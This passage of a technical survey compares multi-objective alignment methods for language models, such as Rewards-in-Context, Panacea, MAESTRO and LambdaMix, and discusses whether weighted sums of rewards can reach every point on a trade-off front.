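Here θ₀ is the pre-trained model, s is a fixed scale, A and B are low-rank matrices like those in LoRA, and W is a small square matrix between them. Part of W is the same for every user, and a linear layer computes the rest from the preference vector. Lin and colleagues prove that W also lets an adapter of rank r combine r² independent patterns of change instead of r, so a rank of 8 gives 64 patterns.

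Because that layer is linear, the reward model for an even split has exactly the average of the parameters for (1, 0) and (0, 1). *UniARM* (2026), which builds on the same family of reward models, also describes PARM as a linear combination of parameters and GenARM as a combination of outputs. PARM is a form of parameter mixing, applied to the reward model instead of the language model. The parts being averaged were trained together for all the preferences, which should reduce the errors that come from averaging separately trained models, as rewarded soups does.

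A PARM system runs two models for every token, the frozen model and the reward model, however many objectives there are. Lin and colleagues, who developed PARM, tested it on the safety and assistant tasks and report that its responses matched the requested preferences better than those of earlier methods, with less computation per token. They also used a 7-billion-parameter PARM to guide a frozen model with 65 billion parameters. PARM is less flexible than GenARM, since adding an objective to GenARM means training one more reward model, while PARM's single reward model would have to learn the new objective alongside the old ones.

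## Training one model that takes the preference as input

PARM trains a single reward model to cover every balance and leaves the language model frozen. Conditioned models apply the same idea to the language model itself, which is trained to take the preference as input. In most versions, each training step gives the model a random preference vector. The model writes responses and learns from the sum of their rewards, weighted by that vector. The versions differ mainly in how the preference enters the model and which preferences are used in training.

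### Writing target rewards into the prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses supervised training, without reinforcement learning or random preference vectors. If each training response comes with the score a reward model gave it, the model learns to write higher-scoring responses when the prompt asks for a higher score. The method does this with several scores at once, in three stages.

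1. The reward models score every response in an existing dataset. The developer rescales each objective's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, writes them into the prompt and trains the model to reproduce the response. Poor responses stay in the data because they teach the model what low scores look like.
2. Few responses in the data score near the front, so the model writes 20,000 new ones. Each prompt asks for the highest score on every objective except one, whose target is random. The reward models score the results, and the developer discards any response that is not in the top 30% on at least one objective. The model then trains on the remaining responses, together with original data that passed the same filter.
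3. When a query arrives, a formula turns the user's preference vector into target scores for the prompt.

The formula matters because the model never receives the preference vector. A linear formula would set each target in proportion to its preference, so an even split between two objectives would put both targets halfway up their score ranges. Yang and colleagues derive a family of alternatives, indexed by a number p, from a simplified optimization problem. With p = ∞, the target is the maximum score for any objective with at least an equal share of the preference, and the targets for the others shrink in proportion to their preferences. The table gives the targets for two made-up objectives whose scores range from −2 to 3.

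| Preference vector | Linear | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 3 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.6 and 0.0 | 3 and 1 |
| (1, 0) | 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 |

For an even split, setting p = ∞ makes the target the best score on both objectives. The data may contain no response that scores this well, so the method relies on the model getting as close as it can. In the experiments, p = 2 and p = ∞ gave very similar fronts, both better than the linear formula's.

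These formulas all use only the lowest and highest score on each objective, so they don't depend on the shape of the front. Training therefore doesn't teach the model which compromise has the highest weighted sum for a user with weights (0.7, 0.3). That user gets whatever the model writes when the prompt specifies scores of 3 and 1.

Yang and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with small reward models, and compared it with rewarded soups and with MORLHF trained at five preference vectors. Rewards-in-Context had the best Pareto front on both assistant pairs (helpfulness with harmlessness, and helpfulness with humour) and on both Reddit summary pairs. The first training stage alone gave a fairly good front, and the second improved it. MORLHF also consistently beat rewarded soups on the assistant task, which suggests that averaging parameters gives worse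 trade-offs when the objectives conflict.

Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could write harmful targets into the prompt. Any model that lets users set their own balance has the same weakness, so a developer may need to restrict the settings users can choose.

### Putting the preference into the parameters

Panacea leaves the prompt alone and gives each layer a low-rank adapter, which is a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a number (its singular value) that sets its strength. With two objectives, the adapter has the form

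σ₁P₁ + … + σₖPₖ + s × (w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂)

The P patterns and their strengths are the same for every user. Each Q pattern belongs to one objective, and its strength is the user's preference for that objective times a common scale s. In training, Panacea draws a preference vector, sets these strengths and updates the patterns on the matching weighted objective. According to Lee and colleagues, it draws vectors uniformly but gives extra weight to those with a single objective. Serving a new preference takes little compute because only w₁ and w₂ change, but each objective can change the model's behaviour through only one pattern per layer.

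Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Wang, Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the preference control more parameters. It keeps replicas of part of the network and combines them according to the preference vector. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step as happening in the attention layers, which compute how much each token draws on the others. Unlike rewarded soups, CLP trains the replicas as a mixture, so they learn to work together.

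The two-parameter example from Xie and colleagues shows how training the mixture can help. The first reward peaks at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Suppose a developer trains two sets of parameters together on three preference vectors, using the average of the two sets for the even split. The best first set is then (1, 0.58) rather than (1, 1), and the best second set is (3, −1.11) rather than (3, −1). The table gives the weighted sum for each preference. The highest possible score on either objective is 0.

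| Method | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, averaged | 0 | −3.50 | 0 |
| Two sets trained together | −0.18 | −2.88 | −0.04 |
| One model per preference | 0 | −2.60 | 0 |

Training the two sets of parameters together recovers about two-thirds of the loss at the even split but performs slightly worse at the ends. It does not reach the front from per-preference training, because a straight line between two sets of parameters cannot pass through all three best models.

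### Which preferences to practise

Writing the preference vector into the prompt needs no change to the network, but Lee and colleagues report that the CLP researchers found this method especially sensitive to which vectors the model sees in training. The model followed the requested preference better when those vectors came from a narrower distribution.

Most developers draw the preference vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter α per objective. With two objectives, (1, 1) makes every balance equally likely, (5, 5) concentrates on balances near an even split, and (0.5, 0.5) favours the extremes. Lee and colleagues trained a model with each setting. For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) worked best. For humour and helpfulness, (5, 5) worked worst and the front collapsed, but (0.5, 0.5) restored it. A developer can't tell in advance which setting a new pair of objectives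 needs.

MO-ODPO, by Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), shows the same sensitivity. The best α was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. For each prompt, the method draws a preference vector, writes it into the prompt and samples two responses from the model. It labels the response with the higher weighted sum of rewards as preferred and applies the ordinary DPO loss.

That loss uses only the order of the two responses, which is a problem when the model's responses differ little. Suppose response A scores 0.8 and 0.3 on the two objectives and response B scores 0.5 and 0.2. A wins at every preference vector, so the model learns nothing from the pair about balancing the objectives. If B scored 0.5 and 0.6 instead, A would win only when the first objective had a preference weight above 0.5. The front can therefore widen only if the starting model already writes responses that are better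 on one objective and worse on the other.

Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and its front stayed collapsed when they tried three learning rates, three values of α and two of β. Further passes through the data moved the front outwards slightly but did not spread it. Gupta and colleagues had reported a spread front, but they trained for longer on a larger model, PaLM 2, and updated all its parameters instead of using low-rank adapters. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setting, so it is not evidence that the method fails in general.

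### MAESTRO: changing the practice during training

MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, adjusts the distribution of preferences during training. The prompt gives the preference as percentages, followed by a short description of each objective.

1. The model answers 8 prompts with preference vectors from the current distribution, and the system estimates which preferences earn low returns.
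2. The system multiplies each α by exp(−η × g), where g is the estimated effect of raising that α on the average return, and η sets the step size. If raising α would produce preference vectors that earn less, g is negative and α grows.
3. The model answers 64 more prompts with vectors from the new distribution, and PPO updates it on the weighted sum of rewards minus the KL penalty.

The first step uses each reward's approximate rank within the batch instead of the raw reward. Otherwise, the objective with the widest range of scores would have the most influence on the distribution.

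The argument for this scheme is that an average can hide low returns for a group of preferences. Suppose 10% of the practice preferences are hard to serve. A change that raises the return by 0.5 for the other 90% and lowers it by 0.5 for that group raises the average by 0.4, so training on the average favours it. An adversary that shifts practice towards preferences with low returns makes the change less attractive.

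MAESTRO's "worst-served" preferences are those with the lowest return, which may not be those furthest below what the model could achieve. The best possible return at an even split between two objectives can't be higher than the average of the best returns at the two ends, and is usually lower, since one response rarely gets top scores on two conflicting objectives. MAESTRO can therefore shift training towards the middle even if the model is already doing as well there as it can. Lee and colleagues do find far higher returns at the ends than in the middle. The extra training does no harm if one model can serve every preference at once, but otherwise it takes effort away from the ends.

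On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives, with the larger gain on humour and helpfulness. The descriptions of the objectives also helped, since removing them shortened the front at its ends. Using each reward's known range instead of its rank changed the results very little, so using the rank is mainly a convenience.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to follow preferences in general. They took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it for humour and helpfulness, then did the reverse with a model trained on humour and helpfulness. Each model traced most of a trade-off front, over a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's with the same prompts. This is an easy test, because both pairs include helpfulness, and the harmlessness and humour scorers partly agree, as Shi and colleagues'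 expert models showed.

### How MAESTRO compared with parameter mixing

The most careful comparison between conditioned models and parameter mixing uses the BeaverTails dataset. Lee and colleagues trained with each method five times, using the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and small reward models as in their other dialogue tests. The table shows the averages of the five runs.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Inner product, same pair | Worst-served return, same pair | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness |
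|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 8.87 |
| Bone Soup | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 6.98 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 5.54 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 4.46 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 4.55 |

Both forms of parameter mixing had higher hypervolume than the two older conditioned models and lower hypervolume than MAESTRO. The standard deviations for the first column lie between 0.08 and 0.32, so chance is unlikely to explain the order. Ranking by inner product, which doesn't depend on a reference point, swaps only the last two. Conditioning a model on the preference therefore doesn't guarantee a better front than mixing.

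MAESTRO's lead on humour and helpfulness is less clear. Its hypervolume is 27% larger than Bone Soup's, but Lee and colleagues describe the two plotted fronts as comparable.

MORLHF appears only in the plots, where MAESTRO matches or exceeds it. Without a hypervolume for MORLHF, readers can't tell how much each method loses or gains relative to per-preference training. Lee and colleagues discuss prediction mixing but did not test it, so we don't know whether MAESTRO would beat MOD on the same prompts and reward models.

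The comparison with the baselines was reasonably fair. Panacea had no released code that would run in this setting, so Lee and colleagues reimplemented it and searched over learning rates. They also retrained MAESTRO and Bone Soup at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better Pareto front at all three.

All the methods trained with PPO used the same β, but the KL penalty affects a conditioned model differently. With two objectives, each one pulls on the behaviour the model shares across preferences only about half as strongly as an expert's single objective pulls on the expert. Lee and colleagues calculate that β should be half as large for a conditioned model with two objectives. A side experiment with smaller penalties improved MAESTRO's fronts, though it also relaxed another limit on how far the model could move. If the equal β affected the ranking, it probably held MAESTRO back.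 Measuring how far each model moved would settle this, but the published tables don't report it.

### Adapters that train together

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, combine CLP's idea of training the mixture with small adapters. Their method, LambdaMix, freezes the base model and gives it one adapter per objective. With a fixed scale left out, each layer becomes

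frozen layer + w₁ × adapter₁ + w₂ × adapter₂

Each training update works as follows.

1. The system picks a preference vector and mixes the adapters in those proportions.
2. The mixed model writes eight responses to each prompt.
3. The reward functions score every response on both objectives. The system rescales each objective's scores within the group of eight, so that neither dominates through its range.
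4. The system combines the rescaled scores using the same preference vector and updates both adapters. It uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that judges each response against the others in its group.

Both adapters learn from both objectives, so neither is an expert in the sense that rewarded soups uses.

LambdaMix cycles through four preference vectors during training: the two single-objective ones, the even split and one random draw. All four start at the even split and then spread out. By update 30 of 500, the formula has moved the two single-objective vectors to about 98% on one objective. LambdaMix therefore spends most of its training at or near single-objective preferences and a quarter of it at the even split. It relies on interpolation for most other balances that users might request.

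Karouzos and Aletras tested it on newer models than most studies use, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In the main test, the models answered questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and two 7-billion-parameter models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with several methods, including MOC, from *One Model for All* (2026), which writes the preference into the prompt and explicitly constrains how rewards should correspond to preferences. The table gives hypervolumes, and the "specialists" are five models that they trained with GRPO at different preference vectors.

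| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.874 | 0.855 |
| Preference in the prompt | 0.440 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.796 |
| Panacea | 0.373 | 0.633 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| MOC | 0.353 | 0.527 | 0.710 | 0.707 |
| Averaged experts (rewarded soups) | 0.624 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.748 |
| HoE | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.766 |
| Specialists | 0.471 | 0.756 | 0.740 | 0.750 |
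| Untuned model | 0.367 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.697 |

LambdaMix beat averaged experts on all four models. On the two larger Qwen models, at least one LambdaMix setting dominated every setting of every other method, so its lead there doesn't depend on the choice of reference point. Panacea did worse than parameter averaging on every model, as it had on BeaverTails. Putting the preference in the prompt did better than averaging on the three Qwen models but much worse on Olmo.

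The second task used maths problems with extra instructions, such as a word limit, and simple rules to check whether the answer was correct and the instructions were followed. LambdaMix again beat averaging on all four models, by 0.810 to 0.685 on Qwen3.5-9B. The prompt-conditioned model lost to averaging on all four. The ranking of prompting and averaging therefore changes with the task and the model, so general claims about either are hard to support.

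An ablation on Qwen3.5-9B shows where LambdaMix's advantage on the safety task comes from. During training, Karouzos and Aletras fixed the adapter mixture, the preferences in the reward, or both at an even split. They then tested every version at eleven mixtures. The last two columns give the gap between the highest and lowest average scores across those mixtures.

| Version | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
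|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Only the mixture varies | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Only the reward preferences vary | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Nothing varies | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The ranges depend on varying both together, since every other version barely responds to the preference vector. However, the version trained only on an even split still reached a hypervolume of 0.820, higher than any rival method on this model. Nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over the prompt-conditioned model therefore remains without training on a range of preferences. Some of that lead may come from LambdaMix training two adapters, while the prompt-conditioned model trains one of the same rank.

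LambdaMix's wider range is probably the more useful result for users. Across the eleven settings on Qwen3.5-9B, helpfulness moved by 0.51 and harmlessness by 0.73 with averaged experts, and each moved by nearly 2 points with LambdaMix. Average scores moved in the requested direction with one exception, but single replies are less predictable. In one example about manipulative marketing, the reply at the fully helpful setting scored 7.8 for harmlessness, while the evenly balanced one scored 5.8.

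Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The prompt-conditioned baseline received only labels such as "pku_helpfulness", without descriptions of the objectives, which Lee and colleagues found to help. The tables report no variation between training runs. Rescaling the rewards within each group helped every model in the safety task, two of four in the maths task, and neither of the two in a third task, which was rewriting comments to hide personal details. On that third task, LambdaMix without rescaling scored higher than the averaged experts on Qwen3.5-9B (0.438 against 0.419), but the test had only 111 comments, so the difference could easily be noise.

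HoE, which routes between experts, beat LambdaMix on Olmo in both the safety and maths tasks, but the Olmo safety figures are not quite consistent. The front made by averaging two experts should match those experts at its ends, which differ by 2.95 in helpfulness. But the five specialists that include those experts, trained with rescaled rewards, span only 0.53 in helpfulness. HoE uses the same two experts, so its safety lead on Olmo may depend on which figure is right.

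No published work compares LambdaMix with MAESTRO. MAESTRO changes only the prompt, while LambdaMix changes the parameters, so a developer could in principle combine MAESTRO's choice of practice preferences with LambdaMix's adapters.

### Why studies rank Rewards-in-Context differently

Studies agree that Rewards-in-Context beats rewarded soups on summaries but disagree about dialogue. Its developers found that it did better on every pair of objectives they tested. Xie and colleagues found that it did better on a summarization pair but worse on dialogue. Lee and colleagues also found a split, with Rewards-in-Context reaching a larger hypervolume than rewarded soups on summaries and a smaller one on both BeaverTails pairs.

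Yang and colleagues offer a likely reason for the agreement on summaries. The untuned Llama 2 already scored well on faithfulness. Supervised training on preferred summaries, the usual first step before reinforcement learning, raised the other scores but lowered faithfulness. MORLHF and rewarded soups started from this supervised model and had difficulty raising faithfulness again. Rewards-in-Context starts from the untuned model and trains on summaries labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so users can prompt it for a high faithfulness score.

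Dialogue offers no such advantage, and the result there depends more on how well each study ran PPO. A model trained with reinforcement learning can move well beyond the responses in the dataset, while Rewards-in-Context learns from existing responses or ones it can write when asked for high scores. A weak PPO baseline would hide that difference. Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as costly and unstable, and people developing a replacement for it have less reason to tune it. Xie and colleagues and Lee and colleagues needed good PPO runs for their own methods, and rewarded soups benefited from the same settings.

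The size of the dataset may also matter. Yang and colleagues trained on about 160,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF, while BeaverTails has only 30,000 training examples, which gives supervised training less to learn from near the front. Another possible cause is that the targets come from the lowest and highest scores in the training data, so a few unusual responses can push them to levels the model has hardly seen. This would affect even-split users most, since p = ∞ sets their targets to the maximum on both objectives.

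The later dialogue results are probably the better guide to how Rewards-in-Context compares with rewarded soups, because neither team invented either method. Re-scoring with new reward models also counted against Rewards-in-Context. The original Rewards-in-Context result may still hold in its own setup, which used more data and a different PPO configuration. Separating the causes would require training both methods on the same dialogues, starting once from the untuned model and once from the supervised one, and reporting how much PPO was tuned.

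## When a weighted sum of rewards misses a trade-off

Most of the methods so far aim for the model with the highest weighted sum of rewards. They will miss a good trade-off if no preference vector gives it the highest weighted sum. Researchers disagree about whether this happens with language models.

### Which results a weighted sum can find

Suppose a developer plots every achievable result, with one objective on each axis. Results with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the preference vector sets its slope. For (0.5, 0.5) the line drops one unit for every unit it moves to the right, and for (0.8, 0.2) it drops four units. Raising the weighted sum slides the line up and to the right without changing its slope. The best result for a given preference vector is the last one the line touches before it leaves the achievable set.

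A supported point is a result that has the highest weighted sum for some preference vector. Lee and colleagues count only vectors that give every objective a weight above zero, because a zero weight can let a dominated result tie with a better one. With weights of (1, 0), for example, results of (5, 1) and (5, 3) have the same weighted sum, although the second dominates the first.

Some points on a front are not supported. Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, with rewards of (0, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (1, 0). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front. The preferences sum to 1, so the middle answer's weighted sum is always 0.4, while the better of the two extreme answers gets at least 0.5. Maximizing the weighted sum therefore never selects the middle answer, even for a user who wants an even balance.

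*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains that weighted sums reach every part of a front only if the front is convex, which here means it has no dents. The middle answer sits in a dent between the other two, so a weighted sum misses it.

### How random choice fills the dent

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A model that gives each extreme answer half the time has average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the middle answer. Choosing the extremes in other proportions gives the other points on the straight line between them.

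A system that picks at random between any two models can likewise reach any average on the line between their results, so the set of achievable averages is convex. At every point on the front of a convex set, some straight line touches the set without cutting through it, so that point has the highest weighted sum for some preference vector. The middle answer is no longer on the front, so skipping it doesn't make the achievable trade-offs worse.

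This argument holds only if the model can choose at random and the goal is high average reward. It doesn't apply to someone who judges each answer separately.

### The proof for language models

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, prove a version of this result for their conditioned model. They show that training on weighted sums recovers the whole front for almost every preference vector, under two assumptions:

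- For every preference vector, the model can reach the highest possible weighted sum.
- The model can represent every probability distribution over responses.

The proof has four steps.

1. Take any two models. Because the model can represent every distribution, some setting of it behaves like the first with probability p and like the second otherwise.
2. That setting's scores are the average of the two models' scores, in the proportions p and 1 − p. The set of achievable scores is therefore convex.
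3. In a convex set, every point on the front is the best result for some weighted sum.
4. Training maximizes the average weighted sum over random preference vectors. If the model fell short on more than a negligible share of them, a better model would have a higher average, so training would not have finished.

Step 2 is exact for average reward, but Zhong and colleagues also apply it to scores that include the KL penalty, where it needs a correction. Suppose the starting model gives each of the two extreme answers half the time. An expert that always gives one of them has a KL divergence of about 0.69 from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the two experts' penalized scores are (0.93, −0.07) and (−0.07, 0.93), which average to (0.43, 0.43). A model that gives each answer half the time is identical to the starting model, so its penalty is zero and it scores (0.5, 0.5).

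The error doesn't change the conclusion, because the KL divergence of a mixture is never more than the average of its parts. Mixing therefore scores at least as well on every objective as step 2 assumes, and the penalized front has no dents either. The DPO score depends on the ratio of two probabilities, so random mixing can lower it below the average of the two models' scores. Prediction mixing averages the log-probabilities, which never lowers the score below that average, so the conclusion also holds for DPO with prediction mixing.

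### The matching result in reinforcement learning

The same question came up earlier for agents acting in a changing environment. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that for more than a decade researchers distrusted weighted sums because they believed the set of achievable results had an irregular shape.

Researchers had already studied agents that pick a complete strategy at random at the start and stick to it, and whose achievable results form a convex set. Lu, Herman and Yu studied the more common kind of agent, which has fixed probabilities for its actions in each state and can't remember earlier random choices. They proved that its achievable results also form a convex set, and that every result on the front maximizes some weighted sum of the rewards.

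A language model also cannot store a random choice, but its earlier tokens record it, and each new token depends on them. If the model happens to open with a refusal, it can go on refusing. It can therefore randomize between whole responses while choosing one token at a time.

One of the paper's examples has two states with two actions in each, so an agent that never chooses at random has four possible strategies. Starting from the first state, these strategies give the following discounted total rewards.

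| Strategy | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Best when the preference for objective 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8.5 | below 0.17 |
| B | 6.5 | 8 | between 0.17 and 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 2.5 | never |
| D | 12.5 | 2 | above 0.5 |

No other strategy in the table dominates C, but no weighted sum selects it. An agent that chooses at random in the first state can reach (10, 4.5), which dominates C.

Lu, Herman and Yu conclude that weighted sums are not the reason algorithms find few points on the front. Most algorithms favour deterministic behaviour, which is enough for one objective but generally not for several, according to *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

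### The claim that weighted sums provably fail

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that fixed preferences "provably" miss the non-convex parts of a language model's front, citing two surveys of multi-objective reinforcement learning. Lu, Herman and Yu had cited the same surveys as examples of the belief they disproved.

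Lu, Wang and colleagues add that random responses from a neural network create a highly non-linear mapping from parameters to objectives. They do, but a non-linear mapping can still produce a convex set. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and gives the first extreme answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). This mapping is non-linear, but the results still form the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Random responses also make dents less likely, because random choice fills them.

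Their experiments don't show a dent either. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on maths problems with rule-based rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. One of their two methods keeps the preferences fixed and multiplies the whole reward by a factor, which is larger when the latest checkpoint has extended the front. With REINFORCE and an emphasis on accuracy, this method averaged 0.805 on accuracy and 0.988 on clarity with responses of 827 tokens, compared with 0.789, 0.977 and 837 tokens for ordinary training. The plotted fronts show the same advantage. The multiplier is always positive and applies equally to every response in a training step, so it doesn't change which result has the highest weighted sum and can't lead training to a result in a dent. Their other method changes the preferences during training, and they report that its front also dominates those of three ordinary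 runs with fixed preferences.

A result that beats another on every objective also has a higher weighted sum, for any preference vector. The ordinary runs had not reached the best weighted sum for their own preferences, so the gains suggest incomplete training. This argument is approximate, because the conciseness reward is pass-or-fail while the comparison uses response length. If a dent in the front had caused the difference, the new results would lie between those of the ordinary runs without dominating any of them. Three fixed preference vectors are also too few to show where a front has gaps.

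In *ParetoHqD*, Gu and colleagues more cautiously write that concave fronts "may arise" in alignment and that weighted sums can't reach the middle of one. Their illustration is about selecting training examples, and there the claim is correct. A developer who keeps only the examples with the highest weighted sum will never keep one that scores (0.4, 0.4) if others score (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the paper's stated goal is to maximize the average rewards of a model's responses, and a model trained on a mixture of the two extreme examples can average (0.5, 0.5).

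Their other objection is that a weighted sum gives the same value to all examples on the same line. With equal weights, answers that score (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) get the same total, and Gu and colleagues argue that training on both teaches the model conflicting patterns. The convexity argument doesn't answer this objection, because under that argument such a mixture counts as a good even balance.

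### Where dents could still appear

The assumption most open to doubt is that a model can represent every distribution. Zhong and colleagues call it easy to satisfy, but Lee and colleagues call it an idealization for any single network.

A made-up model shows how a weighted sum of rewards can miss a trade-off. The model writes two sentences, each independently helpful with probability θ and cautious otherwise. On the two rewards, two helpful sentences score (1, 0), two cautious ones score (0, 1), and one of each scores (0.4, 0.4). The model's best even balance is an average of (0.45, 0.45), at θ = 0.5. For any preference weights that sum to 1, the weighted sum there is 0.45, but it is at least 0.5 at θ = 0 or θ = 1, so training on weighted sums always ends at one of those extremes.

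If the model could read its first sentence, it could keep the same style and average (0.5, 0.5). Real language models read everything they have written, so such dents should be less common. A small adapter might still be unable to represent some mixtures, and neither side of the dispute has measured how often that matters.

A system that always picks the most probable token gives one answer per prompt, so it can't fill the dent on a single prompt. This matters less for published fronts, which average over many prompts. On 2,000 prompts like the three-answer one, a deterministic model could give one extreme answer to some prompts and the opposite one to the rest. Varying the split would give 2,001 evenly spaced points from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

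The dent in the trade-off curve matters most to users who judge each answer separately. With preferences split evenly, Lee and colleagues' model answered a question about which animals one can hunt for fun with a list and legal advice. A model that gave the full list half the time and refused the other half might have an equally good average reward, but few users would think it balanced. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses such cases by comparing the whole distribution of rewards instead of the average. Under that comparison, the model that alternates between listing and refusing doesn't automatically dominate the one that compromises.

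Experiments give little evidence about whether real fronts have dents. Zhong and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on BeaverTails with three random seeds and got smooth, convex fronts, which they say agree with the theory. But successful training on weighted sums finds only supported points, which form a convex front even if the true front has dents.

Panacea's comparison with a Tchebycheff objective is better evidence, because this nonlinear combination can reach into dents in the front and would have had an advantage if they were large. Starting from Llama 1, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.317 with the Tchebycheff objective and 0.322 with weighted sums. Starting from Llama 2, it was 0.334 and 0.337. But these differences are tiny, and the runs used DPO and measured how accurately each model's implied rewards predicted people's choices, not the rewards of its responses.

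### Even preferences give uneven results

Weighted sums can also cover the front unevenly, even when it is convex. Das and Dennis point out that evenly spaced preference vectors often give unevenly spaced results. Each preference vector sets a slope, and the result is the point where the front has that slope. If the slope hardly changes along most of the front, a small range of preference vectors covers that whole part.

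The table shows this for two made-up fronts, a quarter circle (r₁² + r₂² = 1) and a curve closer to a straight line (r₁^1.2 + r₂^1.2 = 1).

| Preference vector | Result on the quarter circle | Result on the flatter front |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.56, 0.56) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.55, 0.83) | (0.12, 0.93) |
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.39, 0.92) | (0.01, 0.99) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.24, 0.97) | (0.00, 1.00) |

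On the flatter front, eight of the usual eleven preference vectors give results almost at the ends. A user who wanted rewards of (0.30, 0.80) would have to set the preference vector to about (0.45, 0.55).

In published plots, a perfectly trained method can therefore show a cluster of points at each end of the front, and the gap between the clusters lowers the method's hypervolume. Adding preference vectors near the middle would fill the gap.

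### Jumps on a flat stretch

The extreme case is a front with a completely straight stretch. For one preference vector, the lines of equal weighted sum are parallel to the stretch, so every result on it has the same weighted sum. Among these results, any other preference vector selects one of the two ends.

In the two-state example, strategies B and D are the ends of such a stretch. The best result is (6.5, 8) at a preference of 0.49 for the first objective and (12.5, 2) at 0.51. The weighted sum is about 7.3 in both cases, but the score on the first objective nearly doubles. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a proof that the best weighted sum is a continuous, piecewise-linear function of the preferences, so it changes without jumps even at preferences where the individual scores jump.

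A developer can't reliably get a balanced result this way. Lu, Herman and Yu note that nobody knows the exact preference vector in advance and that the slightest error in it leads to one end of the stretch. Even with the exact vector, training could stop anywhere on the stretch, because all the results there are equally good under that vector.

A language model's average over prompts probably changes more smoothly than in this example. The preference at which a helpful answer overtakes a cautious one varies from prompt to prompt, so the average moves in many small steps as the preference changes, though the answer to any one prompt can still change abruptly.

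### How the KL penalty smooths the front

Lu, Herman and Yu fix the jumps by adding an entropy bonus to every objective. The bonus rewards randomness and is highest when an agent spreads its choices evenly. It bends the straight stretches outwards, so each preference vector has exactly one best result, which changes continuously with the preferences.

The KL penalty does the same for language models. If the starting model gives every answer the same probability, the penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus apart from a constant. The table shows the average rewards at the optimum for the three-answer example with such a starting model, calculated from the exact solution.

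| Preference vector | No penalty | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.18, 0.78) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.15, 0.83) | (0.40, 0.54) |
| (0.49, 0.51) | (0, 1) | (0.27, 0.73) | (0.44, 0.53) | (0.46, 0.48) |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.53, 0.44) | (0.48, 0.46) |

With β at 0.1, the results move smoothly from one end of the front to the other. With β at 0.5, they are even less sensitive to the preference vector, but the model no longer reaches the ends. Lu, Herman and Yu found a similar drawback on a simulated hopping robot. Stronger bonuses made training faster and steadier, but the strongest lowered final performance.

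A very small penalty has little smoothing effect. The odds between the two extreme answers are exp((w₁ − w₂)/β) to 1. With β = 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used, changing the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.49) moves the odds from even to about 500 million to 1. Their rewards had a different scale, so this figure is only illustrative.

### What this means for comparing methods

MORLHF, prediction mixing, MAESTRO, MO-ODPO, LambdaMix and the usual version of Panacea all try to maximize a weighted sum of rewards. If the true front had concave regions, all of them would miss the same trade-offs there. A gap between any two of these methods must therefore have another cause, such as inaccurate experts, incomplete training or a different distance from the starting model.

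Zhong and colleagues report that on BeaverTails, with Llama 1 7B as the starting model, Panacea had a better Pareto front than eleven models trained separately at evenly spaced preference vectors. In theory, separate training should do at least as well. Zhong and colleagues suggest that what Panacea learns for one objective also helps with the other, but too little tuning of the eleven separate runs would also produce this gap.

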